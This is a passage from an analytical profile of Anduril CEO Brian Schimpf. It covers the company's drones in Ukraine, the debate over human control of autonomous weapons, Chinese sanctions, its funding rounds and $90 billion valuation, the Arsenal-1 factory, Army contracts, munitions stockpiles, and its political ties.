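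This explains why Altius was a poor purchase for Ukraine. It explains the jamming less well, because losing a radio link has little to do with whether a drone is launched from an aircraft or a truck. Price connects the two problems, since an army can accept that jamming defeats half its drones if each costs $500, but at $400,000 it needs most of them to get through. Schimpf also said that defence hardware takes repeated attempts and "may work for a while until it doesn't". That fairly describes fighting an enemy who adapts, but equally cautious sales claims from Anduril would have served its customers better.

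### Human responsibility for the use of force

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Altius does not have to work this way, since an operator can choose each target. But the software that helps a drone recognise a tank could also let it attack one without an operator's approval.

In July 2024, Axios asked Schimpf when robots alone would fight wars, and he answered "never" (*Anduril CEO*, 2024). He argued that wars are about forcing people to give in, so they will always have a human side, though this does little to settle who will choose the targets.

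He said more about that in the Andreessen Horowitz interview, posted on January 28, 2025. He said that military commanders are accountable for the effects of the weapons they use, and he thought this was the right system. He called an AI that decided who lives and dies a "crazy version" that nobody wanted. He also argued that it would be unethical not to use AI in war, because it could give people better information for very serious decisions. In his example of an attack on an airfield, a commander sends out waves of drones that plan their own routes and search for threats. When they find one, they prompt a person to decide whether to engage.

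The objection is that the person's answer may mean very little. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that experts expected faster computers and direct links between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially when armies use drones in swarms. Suppose one operator supervises 60 drones, and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. The operator then has ten seconds on average for each decision, which may be enough to press a button but leaves almost no time to notice that a supposed military truck is an ambulance.

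Schimpf argues that automation frees people from mechanical work and so gives them more time to judge. This is plausible when software removes false alarms and leaves a few important decisions, but less so when it increases the number of attacks a force can make, which he also wants. He accepts that the amount of automation is undecided. In the same interview, he said that once the targeting process is fast, the rest is a question of "policy and degree and scope" for the company to work out with the military. He does not want to design anything that would rule out more advanced automation later. Anduril would start with simple, predictable functions and add others as trust grew.

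His principle of accountability therefore allows weapons that pick their own targets, because the commander who launches one can be responsible for it, just as a commander is responsible for laying a minefield. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the subject, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that American and international law essentially require human responsibility and accountability for the use of force. Neither he nor Schimpf says that a person must approve every strike.

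Schimpf told Garfinkle in 2026 that Anduril's products had killed people and would do so again. "I don't ever celebrate it," he said. He hopes that future wars will destroy infrastructure rather than people.

### China's sanctions

In June 2024 the United States approved the sale of up to 291 Altius-600Ms to Taiwan, along with smaller attack drones from another company, AeroVironment. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and objects to all such sales. On July 12 its foreign ministry imposed sanctions on Anduril, five other American companies and five executives, including Schimpf. Wang (2024), in the state newspaper China Daily, also lists Matt Grimm and Gregory Kausner, Anduril's senior vice-president of global defence. The other two worked for AeroVironment.

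The order froze any assets the companies and executives had in China and barred the executives from entering the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Sanctions Six US Defense Companies for Taiwan Arms Sale* (2024). WorldECR's *China retaliates over fresh US arms sale to Taiwan* (2024) reports that the order also banned people in China from doing business with the executives. Anduril lost no customers, since American law already prevented it from selling weapons to China. Losing Chinese suppliers would be more serious for an American weapons maker. Harrison and Maini count about 80,000 parts in US weapons that depended on Chinese supply chains in 2025.

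Schimpf told Lux Capital that the sanctions meant "we're doing something right". He attributed them to the loitering munitions for Taiwan, which he said he was proud to supply. He also joked about China seizing his property there, though he apparently had none. The deliveries went ahead, and Taiwan's army told Reuters that it received 131 Anduril drones in 2025. That December, China announced further sanctions after another American arms sale. *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military-Related Companies and Senior Executives* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Area-I, Dive Technologies and Blue Force Technologies, as well as Palmer Luckey, whom the first order had left out.

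## Factories, large contracts and a $90 billion valuation, August 2024 to December 2026

In August 2024, a month after China imposed sanctions on Schimpf, Anduril raised $1.5 billion to build weapons factories. It raised another $2.5 billion in June 2025 and $5 billion in May 2026. A sale of employees' shares in October 2026 valued the company at about $90 billion. By then Anduril was building uncrewed jets in Ohio, and the US Army had signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $20 billion of the company's products.

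### Three rounds in 21 months

Founders Fund and Sands Capital led Anduril's Series F round in August 2024. Founders Fund also led Series G in June 2025, investing $1 billion. Mathews (2025) reported in *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation* that this was the fund's largest single investment ever. Anduril said it would spend the money on acquisitions, new products, its Arsenal-1 factory in Ohio, and hiring in the United States, Australia and Europe.

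Schimpf announced Anduril's $5 billion Series H, led by Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, on May 13, 2026. The money was for factories, research and the infrastructure to mass-produce weapons. The round raised nearly as much as all of Anduril's earlier rounds combined.

| Date | Sale | New money for Anduril | Valuation | Revenue in the previous year | Valuation divided by that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
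| August 2024 | Series F | $1.5 billion | $14 billion | About $0.5 billion | 28 |
| June 2025 | Series G | $2.5 billion | $30.5 billion | $1 billion | 31 |
| May 2026 | Series H | $5 billion | $61 billion | $2.2 billion | 28 |
| October 2026 | Tender offer | None | About $90 billion | $2.2 billion | 41 |

The revenue figures come from the company. Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026) cites Schimpf for the 2025 figure. He also said the workforce nearly doubled that year.

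Up to Series H, Anduril's valuation grew about as fast as its revenue, so investors paid a similar multiple of revenue as the business grew. That multiple rose in October, when the $90 billion valuation was about 21 times the $4.3 billion in revenue Anduril expects for 2026. The May valuation of $61 billion was only 14 times the same forecast. The 28 in the table is based on a different revenue figure, so it isn't comparable with these multiples.

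Lockheed Martin was worth $130 billion in July 2026, less than twice its annual sales. To be worth $90 billion at twice its annual sales, Anduril would need $45 billion a year in revenue, more than ten times its forecast for 2026. Investors are therefore betting on many more years of fast growth and on profits that Anduril doesn't yet make. In May 2026 Garfinkle described the company as far from profitable and wrote that its factories could take decades to pay off. Schimpf told her "we could be a trillion-dollar company" if things went roughly as planned.

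Some defence start-ups were raising money at 50 or 100 times their expected revenue. *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the 'new normal'* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Schimpf said there was "a bit of a bubble". He argued that in any fashionable industry about 90 per cent of the returns go to the top two companies. That theory favours Anduril, the largest of the start-ups, though he also said the company had been careful about its own valuation.

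### The tender offer and plans to list

In July 2026 Anduril was discussing another funding round at a valuation of about $100 billion, according to *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026). One idea was for investors to commit in advance to a second round at a higher price. That round could follow within a year and might depend on Anduril meeting financial targets. The company said it had made no decisions. The next share sale was the tender offer in October.

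In a tender offer, unlike a funding round, current and former employees sell shares they already own, so the money goes to them, not to the company, and the number of shares stays the same. An employee who sold 1,000 Anduril shares at the October price of $94.80 received $94,800 before tax.

The offer was open from October 13 to November 9 and had a cap of about $1.3 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*. That is about 14 million shares, or 1.4 per cent of the company, so the $90 billion valuation is based on the price of a small fraction of its shares. Staff in 16 countries could take part, while earlier offers had covered only the United States, Britain and Australia. One of those earlier offers, which Weinberg described in *Anduril Doubles Revenue and Plans $100 Million Employee Tender*, valued Anduril at $14 billion.

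Tender offers let employees sell shares while the company stays private. Schimpf told CNBC on October 15 that this spares them the distraction of a moving share price. In June he had said that a newly listed company's shares tend to do badly over three years if it lists in the middle of a hype cycle, its growth is slowing, or it is more than two years from making a profit. He said Anduril met at least the first condition and asked, "Why would we go out right now? We don't need to."

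In July he told CNBC that Anduril was not rushing to list. In November, Dow Jones reported that the company hoped to list within two years, according to *Anduril says Wall Street is next* (Salley, 2026). The statements are compatible, since the second allows for a listing as late as November 2028. By Schimpf's own test, listing then would be wise only if Anduril expected to be profitable by late 2030. Salley notes that the company had not filed anything with the regulator, publicly hired banks or set a date. A listing would force Anduril to publish audited accounts, letting outsiders check many figures that now come only from the company.

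### Arsenal-1 and the Fury jet

Anduril announced Arsenal-1 in January 2025. The factory stands near an airport in Pickaway County, Ohio, cost about $900 million and has more than five million square feet (about 465,000 square metres) of production space, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026).

Production almost certainly began in March 2026. DroneXL writes that it started about four months before a July target, and SiliconANGLE says the plant opened in March. Both articles appeared before July and describe the start as having already happened. Salley gives July 2026, but may have used the original target date.

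The factory was still at an early stage in October, when Anduril said it had just over 300 employees in Ohio. JobsOhio, the state's development agency, expects Arsenal-1 to employ 4,008 people by 2035. Schimpf told Albergotti that robotic assembly lines did not yet make sense because labour is often a small part of the cost of Anduril's products. The company instead tries to design weapons that are easy to make, and Luckey says car factories should be able to build missiles.

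The first aircraft from the plant was Fury, Anduril's entry in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is meant to develop uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In April 2024 the Air Force had narrowed the competition to Anduril and General Atomics, dropping Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman from that phase. Fury, now also called the YFQ-44A, first flew in October 2025. Even on that flight, its software flew the aircraft while people supervised.

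Anduril then won a production contract. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters*, dates the award to "just weeks" before July 20, and Augment, an investment site, dates it to June. The factory had therefore started making the jets about three months before the Air Force agreed to buy them in quantity. If the Air Force had rejected Fury, Anduril would have had a production line and no main customer. Schimpf's business model involves taking this risk in return for speed, though the Air Force had already chosen to back Fury's development.

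### Contract ceilings and actual orders

In March 2026 Anduril won its biggest contract so far, an agreement with the Army worth up to $20 billion over ten years. It combines more than 120 purchasing arrangements into one built around Lattice. GovConWire's *Anduril Raises $5B in Series H Funding Round at $61B Valuation* calls it a "contract vehicle", an agreement that sets terms in advance so the Army can place orders quickly.

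The $20 billion is the most the Army may order under the agreement. DroneXL points out that no money came with it on the first day. The Army commits money only when it places an order. It could order $300 million of products a year, or $3 billion over the decade, without breaking the agreement. To reach $20 billion, it would have to order an average of $2 billion a year, almost as much as Anduril's revenue in 2025.

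The Army's headset programme shows why such numbers call for caution. Early in 2025 Anduril took over Microsoft's project to build augmented reality goggles, which lay maps and other information over what a soldier sees. Mathews reported that the project was worth up to $22 billion and would supply about 120,000 headsets. The project suited Anduril, whose founders had included a similar headset in their first pitch to investors.

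But the Army decided to mothball 10,000 sets of the goggles, according to a July 2026 Military Times report linked in *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles* (Terrill, 2026). The decision shows that the Army can spend years on a programme with a huge ceiling and then leave the equipment in storage. It doesn't reflect on Anduril's engineering, because Microsoft almost certainly built these sets; the Army had bought about that many before Anduril took over. By December 2025, Anduril had already won a contract to develop a new night vision and mixed reality system, worth $159 million, or less than one per cent of the old programme's ceiling.

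A missile contract from May 2026 is firmer because it sets a minimum. Manufacturing Dive reported that Anduril is to supply at least 3,000 ground-launched Barracuda-500M missiles over three years, with the first deliveries in the first half of 2027.

### The case for mass production

Schimpf has argued for years that the United States buys too few weapons and makes them too slowly. In July 2024 he told Axios that the country was "addicted" to expensive weapons it could not replace. In a letter to investors in January 2026, he wrote that defence companies had merged and moved work abroad after the Cold War, which removed spare capacity. He wrote that they now made missiles in the dozens or hundreds each year, which was enough in peacetime, but that armies at war could use up their precision weapons in weeks.

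An enemy may attack if it thinks it can outlast the American stockpile, so being able to replace fired weapons quickly helps deter it. Chomsky reports in *Anduril raises $5 billion in Series H funding round* that when Anduril published the letter alongside Series H, it said the subject mattered to allied deterrence generally.

Schimpf told Garfinkle that the United States had used about 30 per cent of its Tomahawk cruise missiles in the war with Iran, which began in late February 2026. "We shot a decade of production in about three days," he said. According to DroneXL, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks in the 38-day campaign, while the government had bought an average of 86 a year. At that rate, 1,000 missiles represent nearly twelve years of purchases.

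Schimpf was therefore right about the decade, but three days is very doubtful. It would mean that American forces fired about 860 Tomahawks in three days and hardly any for the rest of the campaign. In June he himself put the figure at about 850 in four weeks. The institute supports his broader point, since it found that the war had also used up about half of the interceptors for two missile defence systems, THAAD and Patriot. But it concluded that the United States still had enough munitions for any plausible war with Iran. It saw a danger of shortages in a war in the western Pacific over the next few years.

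How well Anduril's missiles would fill that gap depends on the target. A Barracuda-500 carries a warhead of about 45 kilograms roughly 800 kilometres, while a Tomahawk carries about ten times as much about twice as far. A thousand Barracudas a year would therefore carry roughly the same total warhead weight as the 90 or so Tomahawks the Pentagon has been buying. They could hit far more separate targets, which is a great advantage against radars, launchers and parked aircraft, but ten small warheads are a poor substitute for one big one against a bunker or a large bridge.

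Anduril also needs a supply of materials to make cheap weapons. Schimpf said in June that the company was looking at how to secure germanium, which is used in infrared lenses, years ahead. He pointed to China's hold on rare earth magnets and other supplies that American industry needs.

### Failed tests and "fighting dirty"

In late 2025 several news reports described Anduril drones crashing in tests and struggling in Ukraine, and Albergotti also mentioned undersea vehicles that had failed. Earlier that year Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, had wondered aloud whether Anduril was "a real company" or only made "toys", according to a person who told Semafor they had heard him.

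Schimpf replied that established contractors would "fight dirty" and said SpaceX had faced the same treatment when it tried to make space travel cheaper. The comparison works for test flights, where a crash destroys one aircraft and may teach the engineers something, but it doesn't address complaints about weapons already in use. DroneXL reports that Anduril's own blog later acknowledged early hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent under intense jamming, so its rivals did not invent the poor results.

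Schimpf gave a better defence in 2026, when he pointed out to Garfinkle that the F-35 fighter had run decades late and that aircraft carriers costing more than $10 billion each had persistent faults, so start-ups were not alone in failing. He also said he asks customers whether they want a product as it is or would rather wait another year, and they nearly always take it now. This can be sensible for an army under attack, since a flawed interceptor may be better than none, but customers can judge that well only if Anduril is frank about how often the product fails.

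### Dependence on Washington

At a staff meeting in Washington in February 2026, an engineer asked Schimpf how much Anduril depended on a few customers. "We have just outrageously concentrated business," he answered. He is addressing this partly by pursuing small deals that may grow. The company also sells to Australia, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and South Korea.

He had been more optimistic with Albergotti two months earlier, arguing that the Pentagon is "not one monolithic entity" because its branches and the groups within them buy separately. This protects Anduril if one programme fails, since the Marine Corps can order Anduril's small Bolt attack drones even if the Army loses interest in headsets. It helps less if Congress cuts the whole defence budget or a new administration turns against the company. Steve Blank, who teaches defence innovation at Stanford, told Garfinkle that if Anduril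 failed, it would be because competitors had "out-lobbied and outplayed" it.

Schimpf, who raised money for Joe Biden, and Luckey, a longtime supporter of Donald Trump, divide Anduril's lobbying by party. This gives the company access whichever party is in power, but under Trump it has also drawn attention to Luckey's part in the lobbying.

In late September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future weapons and battlefields. Luckey leads it with Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reported the concern that Anduril and Musk's company SpaceX could benefit from the study's recommendations.

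Anduril's investors also include Thrive Capital, founded by Josh Kushner, the brother of Trump's son-in-law, and 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. 1789 Capital took its stake in the 2025 round. Since then, Anduril has won 135 government contracts and received about $1.8 billion from them, according to Political Wire's *Another Pentagon Contract Benefits Trump’s Family* (2026), which quotes ABC News. Those figures exclude a deal Trump announced on October 6. ABC described it as a $6.6 billion investment, while Dina reports a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion. The larger figure probably includes money that Anduril plans to spend.

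When CNBC asked Schimpf about Luckey's ties to the administration, he replied, "We win based on the merits." Some of the record supports him. The Air Force chose Anduril's Fury over designs from three much larger companies in April 2024, when Biden was president, and it was the Australian government that bought Anduril's submarines. The family investments do not show that any official favoured Anduril.

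But his answer about how Anduril wins competitions doesn't address the worry about Meridian, which is who decides what the competitions are for. If the study recommends a kind of weapon that Anduril already makes, the company could win the contract fairly and still benefit from its founder's role. Publishing the recommendations and keeping Luckey out of decisions about Anduril's own products would reduce that risk. The study is due to end in late January 2027.
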